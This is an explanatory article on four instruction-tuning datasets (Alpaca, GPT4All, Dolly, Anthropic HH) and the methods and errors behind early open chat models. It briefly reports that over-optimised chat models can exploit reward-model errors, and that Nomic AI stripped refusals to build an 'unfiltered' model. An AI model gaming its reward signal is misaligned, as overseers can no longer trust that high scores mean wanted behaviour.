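# Alpaca, GPT4All, Dolly and Anthropic HH: four instruction-tuning datasets and how they shaped open chat models

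## Base models, instruction tuning and the open chat models of 2023

Alpaca, GPT4All, Dolly and Anthropic HH are public datasets that developers used in 2022 and 2023 to turn raw language models into chat assistants. Each contains many short conversations in which someone makes a request and gets a reply that the model learns from. The datasets differ mostly in who wrote the replies. OpenAI's models wrote those in Alpaca and GPT4All, and employees of the software company Databricks wrote those in Dolly. Anthropic HH contains pairs of replies from Anthropic's own models and records which of the two a crowdworker chose. Several open chat models of 2023 were trained on one of these datasets, and Stability AI trained its StableLM-Tuned-Alpha on all four plus a fifth.

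Every one of those chat models began as a base model, meaning a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text.

### What a base model does with a question

A base model takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The training text contains many questions followed by answers, but also exam papers, where a question is often followed by another question, and forum posts that nobody replied to.

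Willison (2023), in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, calls a language model "a sentence completion engine". To get a poem about pandas, a user would type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue. Meta likewise advised users of its LLaMA base models to phrase a prompt so that the answer they wanted was its natural continuation.

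*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes examples of OpenAI's GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, failing to follow instructions. When asked for a short story in French about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, also in French. When shown a few lines of code and asked what the list C was for, it produced four multiple-choice options without selecting one. Both outputs are plausible as the next lines of a document.

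These are prompts picked to make a point, and GPT-3 did answer the question about code roughly half the time. So the ability is often there and the trouble is getting at it reliably. Still, the failure rate was high. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, ran untuned GPT-3 on 119 tasks, each described to it in words, and found that it usually wrote irrelevant and repetitive text and ran on past the point where an answer should end. It scored 6.8 on ROUGE-L, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap with a reference answer. After instruction tuning the same model scored 39.9. (Part of that jump is probably just learning to stop, since surplus text lowers the overlap.)

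### The instruction-tuning loss

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues the next-token training on a much smaller and more uniform body of text. The developer collects demonstrations, each an instruction with the answer that the model should learn to give, and wraps them in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. For an instruction *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the quantity that training pushes down is

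L = − Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

with the sum running over the answer tokens only. Each term is the penalty for one token: near zero if the model gave that token a probability near 1, and large if it gave it a small one.

A training example might pair the instruction "What is the capital of France?" with a three-token answer: "Paris", a full stop, and an invisible marker that ends the reply. If a base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, the penalties (their negative natural logarithms) are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which add up to a loss of 2.30. Over half of the loss comes from the end marker, because little in the base model's training made the text likely to stop there. Instruction tuning adjusts the model's weights to raise all three probabilities. If they reach 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.26. The model is always scored on the next token of the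 given answer, with the given earlier tokens in front of it, even if it would have started its own answer with "The capital is".

Developers training on a whole dataset usually add up these sums and divide by the total number of answer tokens, so a long answer affects the weights more than a short one. For conversations with several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) applies the same rule to each assistant turn and skips the user turns.

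The formula conditions on the instruction but does not penalise the model for failing to predict it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual justification that an assistant has no need to produce users' questions, so training on them wastes learning signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), which describes a pair of Arabic-English models, follows Alpaca in masking the prompt and adds that this keeps short responses from being penalised. Without the mask, almost everything the model learned from an example with a 200-token instruction and a three-token answer would be about the instruction.

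More recent work casts some doubt on leaving the instruction out of the training loss entirely. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposed counting instruction and answer tokens equally. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) also tested intermediate weights, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets, including a cleaned-up Alpaca. The standard recipe, with zero weight on the prompt and full weight on the answer, did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Full weight on both was best in one. The best settings mostly put a low-to-moderate weight on the prompt and a moderate-to-high weight on the answer, and they beat the standard recipe by about 6.5% on average.

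The gains behind that average varied widely. On cleaned Alpaca, the gain was about 20% for Mistral-7B and under 1% for Llama-3.2-3B. The average is also based on comparing the best of 35 weightings, picked by benchmark score, with a single fixed one, so some of the gain must be luck. The standard loss, which is the relevant one for the models of 2023, looks like a decent default with some room for improvement.

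### Training a small part of the weights: LoRA

Adjusting every weight of a model takes a lot of memory, because the training program must keep extra numbers for each weight it changes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a way around most of this. Their method, low-rank adaptation, freezes the base model's weights and trains small added matrices next to them. Where a layer of the base model multiplies its input by a matrix W₀, the adapted layer multiplies it by

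W₀ + BA

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and only B and A change during training. B starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model.

B and A together have far fewer entries than the matrix they update. A square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the width of the smallest LLaMA model, has about 16.8 million entries. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they have 65,536 entries, or 256 times fewer. Developers can also leave many of the model's matrices unchanged. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000 and training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, with quality on par with full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried. After training, developers can permanently add BA to W₀, so the model runs as fast as before.

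This mattered a great deal to hobbyists and small companies in 2023. Nomic AI trained its original GPT4All model this way, on top of the frozen 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. In *GPT4All*, Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues (2023) put the cost of such a run at about $100, for eight hours on one machine with eight graphics processors.

### Preference pairs, reward models and RLHF

Demonstrations require somebody to write a good answer, and it is often easier to pick the better of two. A preference pair records that choice as two replies to the same conversation, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Anthropic HH consists of such pairs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected them by having crowdworkers talk with a model that offered two replies at each step.

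A choice between two texts gives a chat model nothing to copy token by token, so developers usually train a second model first. This reward model takes in a conversation and a reply and outputs a single number, r. Its loss for one pair is

− log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Say the chosen reply gets 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% probability that a person would prefer the chosen reply, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the other way round the probability is 27% and the loss 1.31. Only the difference counts, so a score means nothing on its own.

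In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chat model then writes replies to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more probable. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score as the chat model drifts from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates people's preferences and too much optimisation can exploit its errors. To measure this problem, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate halves of their data, optimised a chat model against one and scored it with the other. The two scores agreed well up to about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other. The human judgements used to train reward models are also noisy, and Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

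### Learning from another model's answers

The instruction-tuning loss can be computed on any answer, whether a person or a model wrote it. Training one model, the student, on answers written by a stronger model, the teacher, is called imitation. It is a limited form of distillation because the student learns only from the words the teacher produced. With access to the teacher's internals, the student could learn from the teacher's full list of probabilities at each step. Imitation is attractive because anyone who can pay for a commercial model's answers can do it.

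### From InstructGPT to StableLM

OpenAI combined most of these elements in InstructGPT, which Ouyang and colleagues described in March 2022. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked model outputs, and OpenAI tuned GPT-3 first on the demonstrations and then with RLHF. Labelers preferred the result to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter base model. Bai and colleagues published Anthropic's work a month later and released part of their preference data.

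In December 2022 *Self-Instruct* suggested that instruction tuning could rely less on contractors. Wang and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks, had GPT-3 generate about 52,000 more instructions with answers, and tuned GPT-3 on its own output. The tuned model scored 39.9 on the ROUGE-L test, against 40.8 for an early InstructGPT, even though an expert who checked 200 of the generated examples found only 54% of them fully valid.

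Academics lacked a strong base model they could train themselves until Meta supplied one in February 2023. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) presented models of 7 to 65 billion parameters, trained on public data, and reported that the 13-billion-parameter model outperformed GPT-3 on most benchmarks. Meta released the weights only to researchers, but they leaked onto BitTorrent by mid-March.

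On 13 March 2023 a Stanford group announced Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model tuned on 52,000 demonstrations generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues spent under $500 on the data and under $100 on the training (*Alpaca*). By 24 March Databricks had made Dolly by tuning GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on the same data (Willison, 2023). Nomic AI gathered the answers for GPT4All between 20 and 26 March. On 12 April Databricks released Dolly 2.0, tuned on data that its own staff had written and that businesses could use. Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told VentureBeat that other models were already open to commercial use but "won't talk to you like Dolly 2.0" (*Databricks releases Dolly 2.0, the first open, instruction-following LLM for commercial use*).

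StableLM-Tuned-Alpha came later in April, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The model's documentation page, Stability AI's *stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b*, lists supervised fine-tuning as the only method, so Stability AI did not use the preference pairs in the data mixture to train a reward model. Mixing datasets also did not make up for a weak base model. On seven reasoning tests run by Anand and colleagues, tuning raised StableLM's average score from 46.1 to 51.3, while LLaMA 7B averaged 61.0 without tuning and Alpaca averaged 62.5.

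The table below compares the four datasets. Two of its entries for GPT4All differ from what others have reported. Stability AI credits the answers to GPT-4, but Anand and colleagues, who collected them, used GPT-3.5-Turbo. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) list 809,000 dialogues for GPT4All in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an audit of tuning datasets, because they counted a later, larger version. The table's size for Anthropic HH comes from the same audit.

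| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Size | Date | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003, starting from 175 human-written tasks | text-davinci-003 | 52,000 demonstrations | March 2023 | Non-commercial |
| GPT4All (original) | Taken from public datasets, including Stack Overflow questions | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 437,605 demonstrations | March 2023 | None stated in the project's paper |
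| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,000 demonstrations | April 2023 | CC BY-SA 3.0, commercial use allowed |
| Anthropic HH | Crowdworkers | Anthropic's models, with crowdworkers choosing between two replies | 161,000 preference pairs | April 2022; harmlessness data later | MIT |

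## Alpaca and GPT4All: answers written by OpenAI's models

Text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions, wrote both the tasks and the answers for Alpaca. For GPT4All, GPT-3.5-Turbo only answered questions that Nomic AI already had. Some of the problems in Alpaca's data arose because text-davinci-003 wrote tasks that were impossible to do. Nomic AI had problems with GPT-3.5-Turbo's replies and discarded more than half of them.

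### Self-Instruct

The Stanford group took its method from *Self-Instruct*, in which Wang and colleagues had GPT-3 extend their list of 175 example tasks. They put the tasks, each with one worked answer, in a pool, and their program then repeated four steps:

1. The program picks eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by GPT-3 in earlier rounds, and lists them in a prompt. GPT-3 continues the list with new instructions.
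2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning that the answer is one of a few fixed labels. The prompt for this step includes 31 instructions that people have already sorted.
3. GPT-3 writes an input for the instruction, if it needs one, and then the answer. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match.
4. The program discards invalid and repetitive results and adds the rest to the pool.

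Writing the label first fixes a problem that Wang and colleagues noticed with tasks like spotting grammatical errors. When GPT-3 wrote the input first, it usually wrote a grammatical sentence, so nearly every example would have had the same label. If the label is already "ungrammatical", GPT-3 has to write a sentence with an error.

To keep the pool varied, the program adds a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L overlap with every existing one is below 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the pool already contained "Write a poem about cats", the program would reject "Write a poem about dogs", because the two share four of their five words in the same order, an overlap of 0.8. It would accept "Compose some verses on dogs", although this is much the same task. The program also drops instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 can only handle text.

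This process produced roughly 52,000 instructions, with a total of 82,439 pairs of inputs and answers. In the expert's sample of 200 examples, 92% of GPT-3's instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of its answers were acceptable.

One remedy is to get the answers from a better model. Wang and colleagues had text-davinci-003 rewrite every answer in their dataset and tuned GPT-3 on the new version. In human ratings, the resulting model did 10% better than the one tuned on GPT-3's own answers. This change meant that GPT-3 was learning to imitate text-davinci-003 instead of learning from its own output.

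### What Stanford simplified

The Stanford group used text-davinci-003 to write Alpaca's instructions as well as its answers. This made the pipeline much simpler because they could tell the model what they wanted, whereas Wang and colleagues could only give GPT-3, a base model, examples to continue.

The prompt calls for 20 varied tasks, each one or two sentences long, with as few repeated verbs as possible. Inputs should contain realistic material and no placeholders. Tasks must not require pictures, sound, or an action such as setting an alarm, and answers should be under 100 words.

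Stanford's documentation describes three other simplifications. The group dropped the separate treatment of classification tasks. It generated one answer for each instruction, where Wang and colleagues had generated two or three. It also had the model write tasks in batches, each with its instruction, input and answer, which the group says significantly reduced the cost.

The details are in Stanford's generation code. Each prompt shows three of the 175 human-written tasks, numbered one to three, and text-davinci-003 continues from number four. Tasks written by the model never come back as examples, as some did in Self-Instruct. So errors in early batches could not spread to later ones, but all the variety had to come from the 175 seeds and the randomness of the model's sampling. (There are about 878,000 ways to pick three tasks out of 175, so the program was unlikely to repeat a prompt often.)

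The program then filters out instructions of three words or fewer and those of more than 150. It also drops any that contain one of 18 words and phrases, including "picture", "map" and "video", or that overlap too much with an earlier instruction. Finally, it drops instructions that begin "Write a program", because text-davinci-003 tended to add those words to ordinary tasks, which made it unclear whether the answer should be a program or the program's output.

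All of these filters check only the instruction, not the input or the answer, so a record with no answer can get through.

The pipeline produced 52,002 records at about a cent each.

### The format of a record

Every Alpaca record has three fields: an instruction, an input and an output. The input is the material to work on, such as an article to summarise, and it is empty in about 60% of records. The 60% figure comes from *CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of language models' responses, which uses a cleaned version of the dataset. The table shows one record with an input and one without, with the outputs shortened. The record about the Sahara comes from *DONKII* (Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues, 2023), a study of errors in instruction data.

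| Field | Record without an input | Record with an input |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Name two deserts in the Sahara. | Explain why the following fraction is equivalent to 1/4 |
| Input | (empty) | 4/16 |
| Output | … the Great Western Erg and the Great Eastern Erg. | The fraction 4/16 is equivalent … |

Before training, the Stanford group put each record into a template with a fixed opening sentence and a heading for each field. Records without an input got a shorter version. Every record is a single exchange, so Alpaca contains no examples of a follow-up question or a user correcting the assistant.

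Training went through the dataset three times in batches of 128 records, or about 1,200 updates of the weights. This took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs.

### The comparison with text-davinci-003

Taori and colleagues compared Alpaca with text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model whose answers it was trained on. They used test instructions that Wang and colleagues had written for Self-Instruct, which cover everyday uses such as emails, social media and office software. The five students on the Alpaca team judged pairs of answers without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89.

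The result surprised the authors and understandably attracted attention, since a very cheap model had tied with a commercial one. But with only 179 judgements, the sampling error is about seven percentage points either way, so the result is compatible with Alpaca winning anywhere from 43% to 58% of such comparisons.

I would worry more about what the judges could see.

Wang and colleagues had the people who wrote each test instruction grade the answers to it, because they thought many of the tasks, such as writing a program, were beyond ordinary crowdworkers. The Stanford judges had not written the tasks. Judges have little basis for choosing between two equally fluent emails, and they won't penalise a false statement unless they recognise it. The gap between text-davinci-003 and Alpaca is clearer on questions with known answers. On the seven reasoning tests run by Anand and colleagues, text-davinci-003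 averaged 75.7 and Alpaca 62.5. Taori and colleagues cautioned that their evaluation might be limited in scale and diversity.

They also noticed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. Their prompt probably contributed, since it asked for answers under 100 words. In the version of the data that Weber-Genzel and colleagues examined, the average answer has 44 words. A model trained on tens of thousands of such answers learns to write answers of about the same length.

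Alpaca matched text-davinci-003 less closely on facts. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it answered Dar es Salaam, the country's largest city, which Dodoma replaced as capital in 1974. Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca commonly hallucinated, "even compared to text-davinci-003". This suggests that many of its false statements did not come from errors in the training answers. The group later took down its public demo because of hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

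### Errors in the Alpaca data

The training answers contained errors, however. The Stanford group acknowledged in its datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, that some instructions might have no good answer. The group had no plans to update the dataset.

Volunteers corrected Alpaca's records, partly by hand and partly with automatic rules. The engineer Gene Ruebsamen created the AlpacaDataCleaned repository for this work on 21 March 2023, eight days after Alpaca's release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lists the defects reported in the original data: hallucinations, several instructions merged into one, empty outputs, requests for images, wrong answers and nonsensical instructions.

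To check a sample of the corrections, Weber-Genzel and colleagues took 300 Alpaca records that do not appear in the cleaned dataset and paired each with the most similar record that does. Three of them, who were not told which dataset each record came from, judged whether one record in the pair was clearly better because the other contained an error. They counted only unanimous verdicts and identified 146 records with an error.

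That is just under half of the 300 pairs, so the volunteers probably made many of their changes as a matter of taste, or to fix problems too slight for three people to agree on. The sample consists of records that the volunteers had already singled out, so the figure is not an error rate for all of Alpaca.

In one faulty record, the instruction is "Recognize the following bird's species", the input is the placeholder "Image of a bird" in angle brackets, and the answer is "Western Great Egret (Ardea alba maxima)". The prompt had requested realistic inputs, but text-davinci-003 wrote a placeholder and then named a species for a picture that did not exist. Stanford's filter would have caught the record if the word "image" had been in the instruction instead of the input. Training on this record encourages a student model to answer confidently about something it was not given.

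Some other errors came from tasks that needed no input. For these, text-davinci-003 was prompted to write a particular placeholder, and the program replaced it with an empty field only if it matched exactly. Any variant stayed in the data, and Weber-Genzel and colleagues list leftover stubs of this kind among the errors they found. Across Alpaca and two other instruction datasets, they also found bad arithmetic, facts that go out of date, and answers that did not do the task, such as code for calculating an average instead of the average itself.

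Another detail of the code probably cut some answers short. To end a batch, the program set OpenAI's system to stop generating at the characters "20.", which were meant to appear as the last number on the list. A sentence ending in "2020." contains the same characters, so generation would have stopped there too. The program would have kept the unfinished answer, because it discarded an incomplete final task only when the model had hit the length limit.

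Cleaning did not remove every faulty example. *Under the Surface* (2024), a study of text generated by language models, includes one from the cleaned data that is impossible to follow because it refers to a missing image. The study also found that machine-written instruction data was weaker on questions with one specific answer than on open-ended ones. This makes sense, since open-ended questions have many acceptable answers.

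Weber-Genzel and colleagues found that errors in instruction data sometimes carry over directly into the tuned models. Researchers still use Alpaca despite this, often in its cleaned form. *CASTILLO* took its Alpaca prompts from a cleaned version in 2025, and Ruebsamen's repository was updated as recently as March 2026.

### GPT4All: a million replies in a week

The discussion of Alpaca's data influenced the next project directly. Anand and colleagues at Nomic AI cite it as their reason for putting so much work into preparing and cleaning the data for GPT4All. In their week of collecting they gathered about one million replies from GPT-3.5-Turbo, using prompts from three public sources:

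- a subset of OIG, a collection of instruction data from the non-profit organisation LAION
- a random sample of programming questions from Stack Overflow
- a sample of P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, for which researchers and open-source contributors wrote templates that turn existing language-processing datasets into prompts

Nomic AI spent about $500 on the replies, roughly what Stanford had spent on Alpaca's 52,000 records. Each reply therefore cost about a twentieth as much as an Alpaca record, though Nomic AI did not have to pay a model to write the prompts.

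Nomic AI cleaned the data with Atlas, its own tool for exploring large collections of text. Atlas draws each example as a point on a map, with similar examples close together, so a person can spot a suspicious cluster and remove all of it. The team first removed examples where GPT-3.5-Turbo had failed to respond or had produced malformed output, which left 806,199 pairs.

On the map, P3 appeared as large, dense clusters of nearly identical examples. Many of its prompts call for a label or a choice between options, and GPT-3.5-Turbo often answered them with a single word. Nomic AI dropped all of P3, which removed 368,594 pairs, or 46% of what was left, and produced the final set of 437,605. If P3 had stayed in, a large share of the examples would have trained the model to end its reply after a word or two, which is fine for classifying film reviews but not much use in a chat assistant.

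In their later account, Anand and colleagues say more explicitly that they removed data where GPT-3.5-Turbo "refused to respond", along with malformed and very short replies. GPT4All is therefore a skewed record of GPT-3.5-Turbo's behaviour and contains few refusals for a model to learn from. The team also mentions GPT-4's frequent refusals as one of the frustrations that led developers to build open alternatives.

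The original filter must have missed a few refusals, because Nomic AI also offered a separate "unfiltered" model, which Anand and colleagues described as trained on data with every refusal removed.

### What the perplexity test measured

Nomic AI did not ask people to compare GPT4All with other models. Instead it measured perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts a given text. For an answer of *n* tokens with instruction-tuning loss L, the perplexity is

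PPL = exp(L / *n*)

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the base model's total loss of 2.30 over three tokens averages 0.77 per token, which gives a perplexity of 2.15. This means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. After tuning, the total loss falls to 0.26 and the perplexity to 1.09, where a perfect prediction would give 1.

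Anand and colleagues compared GPT4All with what they believed to be the best openly available Alpaca LoRA model, trained by the Hugging Face user chainyo. They computed each model's perplexity on the human-written reference answers in the Self-Instruct test set, which Stanford had also used. GPT4All's perplexities were "stochastically lower", meaning roughly that, for any cut-off, GPT4All had at least as large a share of answers below it as the Alpaca model did.

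Both models were LoRA versions of LLaMA 7B, so they divide text into the same tokens and their perplexities are on the same scale. The result is decent evidence that GPT4All assigned more probability to the kind of answer a person would write.

It is much weaker evidence that GPT4All gave better answers, because neither model had to write any, and a difference in perplexity can come from style as much as from knowledge. Suppose a model would normally answer the question about France with "The capital of France is Paris." It might give a probability of only 0.05 to "Paris" as the first word, and 0.9 to each of the other two tokens. Its perplexity on the reference answer would then be 2.9, worse than the base model's, even though its own answer would be correct.

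Nomic AI also capped every perplexity at 100, since both models had extremely high values on a few tasks. The cap keeps those tasks from dominating the comparison, but it also hides which model did worse on them. The order was reversed on the seven reasoning tests, where an Alpaca LoRA model averaged 62.8 and GPT4All averaged 60.3.

The sample outputs that Anand and colleagues published show that an answer can be well formatted but lack essential content. One gives instructions for leg raises in 13 numbered steps, including advice on breathing and posture, but none of the steps involves lifting a leg.

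### GPT4All-J and Snoozy

Nomic AI kept extending the dataset. *GPT4All-J* (Anand, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2023) describes a version with about 800,000 examples, including the original set. Nomic AI used it to tune GPT-J, whose licence allowed commercial use. The new material included multi-turn conversations, further subsets of OIG and many creative writing tasks.

The team added the creative tasks because earlier GPT4All models tended to discuss how they would write something instead of writing it. In one published sample, the model did more or less this when asked for a film plot, beginning with "The title of your movie plot should be 'The Last Stand'." To get more suitable examples, the team filled in templates that asked for a type of story about some noun in the style of some person. They also removed exact duplicates and prompts under ten characters, some of which were single words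 like "The".

Nomic AI then released four versions of GPT4All-J, and its *Model Card for GPT4All-J* lists the changes to the data. For version 1.1, the company removed examples containing the phrase "AI language model", which GPT-3.5-Turbo often used to introduce a refusal. For version 1.2, it also removed replies like "I'm sorry, I can't answer". For version 1.3, it added Dolly and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, and removed about 8% of the previous version's examples because they were nearly identical in meaning to others. These changes had little effect on reasoning test scores. All four versions averaged between 57.8 and 58.6, and untuned GPT-J averaged 58.4.

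The last of these datasets was for GPT4All-Snoozy, which Nomic AI built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA. It also included Dolly's data, and had 739,259 pairs after cleaning and deduplication. The name "GPT4All" can therefore refer to several datasets of quite different sizes, and the later ones include answers that OpenAI's models didn't write. A developer who combines Dolly with a later version will train on many of the Databricks employees' answers twice.

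## Dolly: questions and answers written by Databricks employees

Databricks released Dolly and Dolly 2.0 less than three weeks apart. It trained only the second on the roughly 15,000 records its employees had written, which it published as databricks-dolly-15k. Developers who list Dolly among their training data mean these records.

### An old model tuned on Alpaca's data

The first Dolly started from GPT-J, a two-year-old model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Conover, Hayes and colleagues (2023) report in *Hello Dolly* that they tuned it on Alpaca's data in 30 minutes on one machine. They named it after the cloned sheep because it was an open-source clone of Alpaca.

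Conover and colleagues published outputs from before and after the tuning. When prompted for a love letter to Edgar Allan Poe, GPT-J produced something like an interview transcript in which one speaker advises against writing love letters to dead people. Dolly produced a letter beginning "Dearest Edgar Allan Poe". When prompted for a list of five science fiction books, GPT-J produced a first-person confession about procrastination. Dolly produced a numbered list of five titles that included *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* twice.

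From such examples, Conover and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement in models like ChatGPT may come from instruction data, not from larger or better base models. But the examples show only that the tuned model attempts the task, and the researchers themselves say that the quality of the text isn't the notable part. A book list can have the right format, for instance, but contain a duplicate.

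### The contest

People who tried Dolly mostly wanted to know whether they could use it commercially. Databricks' answer was "probably not!", according to its launch post for Dolly 2.0, part of which is reproduced in Stephen's Lighthouse's *Free Dolly*. Through its terms, OpenAI sought to prevent customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model. Databricks therefore needed answers that no OpenAI model had written.

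Databricks took its target from InstructGPT, which it understood OpenAI had tuned on about 13,000 demonstrations. Qiita's *Free Dolly* (2023), a Japanese translation of the launch post, describes how Databricks tried to match that number. OpenAI had used 40 contractors, while Databricks had more than 5,000 employees. They were busy with their own jobs, so the company held a contest with prizes for the top 20 contributors and a leaderboard that changed every night. Management had doubted that it would get even 10,000 records, but it got more than 15,000 in a week.

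According to the dataset card, Databricks told contributors not to use generative AI to write either the questions or the answers. The only web source they could use was Wikipedia, and only for certain categories. Halfway through, Databricks let contributors answer colleagues' questions, provided they rephrased them and chose only ones they could reasonably expect to answer correctly.

Databricks kept the instructions short so that more people would finish the task. It acknowledges that this may have made the records less consistent, and warns users "Caveat emptor." The contest probably had a similar effect, because a nightly leaderboard encourages people to write more records without giving them much reason to check their work. The number of participants is also a bit unclear. The launch post credits more than 5,000 authors, which would be roughly the entire workforce, while the dataset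 card says "thousands".

### Eight categories

Seven of the categories came from OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and Databricks added a free-form category, labeled "general_qa" in the data. After later corrections, the dataset has 15,011 records, the figure given in *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025).

| Category | What the contributor wrote | Records |
|---|---|---|
| open_qa | A question calling for general knowledge or an opinion, such as why people like comedy films | 3,742 |
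| general_qa | A free-form question | 2,191 |
| classification | A task of sorting items, or of judging a short text such as a film review | 2,136 |
| closed_qa | A question to answer using only a given passage | 1,773 |
| brainstorming | A request for ideas, such as things to do with friends at the weekend | 1,766 |
| information_extraction | A request to pull names or measurements out of a passage | 1,506 |
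| summarization | A request to shorten a passage | 1,188 |
| creative_writing | A request for something like a poem or a love letter | 709 |

Questions without a passage make up about 40% of the data and creative writing under 5%. The three categories that rely on a passage, usually copied from Wikipedia, account for 30%. Because of those passages, the average prompt has 118 tokens, against 28 in Alpaca, by the count in *How Far Can Camels Go?*

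Each record has an instruction, a context field for the passage, a response and a category. These two come from Argilla's *Curate an instruction dataset for supervised fine-tuning*, a tutorial by a company that makes annotation software:

| Field | Record with a passage | Record without one |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | When was Tomoaki Komorida born? | Which is a species of fish? Tope or Rope |
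| Context | Komorida was born in Kumamoto Prefecture on … | (empty) |
| Response | Tomoaki Komorida was born on July 10,1981. | Tope |
| Category | closed_qa | classification |

Researchers still use Dolly partly for its category labels. *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models* (2026), a study of shortening prompts by rule, draws 664 prompts from Dolly, more than from any other source, and treats its labels as a "human gold standard". The labels are looser than that phrase suggests, since Argilla's sample includes "Is social media good for you ?" under creative writing, and open_qa and general_qa are hard to tell apart. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (2026) trains on Dolly more for its range of tasks, because most of the alternatives it considered cover only one or two kinds.

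### Errors and repairs

Databricks acknowledges that the data may contain typos and factual errors. Many of the known examples come from *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, which He, Garg and Mueller wrote for Cleanlab, a company that sells software for finding such errors. They used Cleanlab's language model to score how trustworthy each response was, then examined the responses with the lowest scores.

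Some mistakes are simple. One response names Rio de Janeiro as the capital of Brazil. Another, which sorts animals into mammals and reptiles, lists the reptiles as "snack, cockroach, caterpillar". In other records, the contributor misread the passage. One passage gives the birth years of four people named Liebers, and the response names Mario, born in 1960, as the oldest, although Matthias was born in 1958.

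A few records seem to be missing part of the question. One instruction asks for superheroes to be sorted into Marvel and DC Comics but doesn't name any, and the response is a list of superheroes. The contributor probably put the list in the wrong field. Training on this record would teach a model to reply to a sorting task with an unsorted list.

Cleanlab's tool makes mistakes too. It flagged a response that says the world celebrates Hindi Diwas on 10 January, which the article corrects to 14 September. But 10 January is World Hindi Day and 14 September is the Indian national observance, so the employee was right. The tool also gave a low score to an answer crediting Alberto Santos-Dumont with inventing the aeroplane, as many Brazilians do. The article doesn't give an error rate for the dataset, and readers can't work one out from a list of the lowest-scoring records. Argilla says only that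 reviewers changed an "important percentage" of the records they checked, most often in the response.

Databricks itself repaired two faults in the dataset. A later version of the file removes the bracketed reference numbers left in passages copied from Wikipedia. *Fix lines with duplicated response*, a correction by srowen that Databricks accepted, deleted three records whose response repeated the instruction. It also removed the passage from 128 records whose response repeated it, which turned them into ordinary open questions. Before the change, the prompts in those 128 records contained the whole answer, so a model could lower its loss by copying.

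The repairs took several attempts. Databricks' *Commit History* shows that the maintainers deleted the data file, restored the original, then uploaded a new version and withdrew it before settling on one with the "recent fixes". Argilla's copy has 15,015 records, the original number, so it probably predates the removal of records. Two models trained on Dolly may therefore have had slightly different training data.

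### Who wrote the records

Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said in Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* that the contributors worked in 40 countries and in many roles, but "it's also a tech company and mostly male employees", with very few doctors or musicians. He hoped others would add to the data as they adopted it.

Search Engine Journal's *Open Source Language Model Named Dolly 2.0 Trained Similarly To ChatGPT* points out that some of the contributors were not native English speakers. The dataset is officially in American English, although Cleanlab's software also found a Dutch text about Good Friday. Every record is a single exchange, so Dolly, like Alpaca, has no follow-up questions.

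The dataset also has few or no refusals because of how Databricks collected it. None of the eight categories calls for declining a request, and employees who made up their own questions would normally choose ones they could answer. Databricks told employees who answered a colleague's questions to skip any they couldn't answer. This helps avoid errors, but it also leaves out the cases where a person would say "I don't know".

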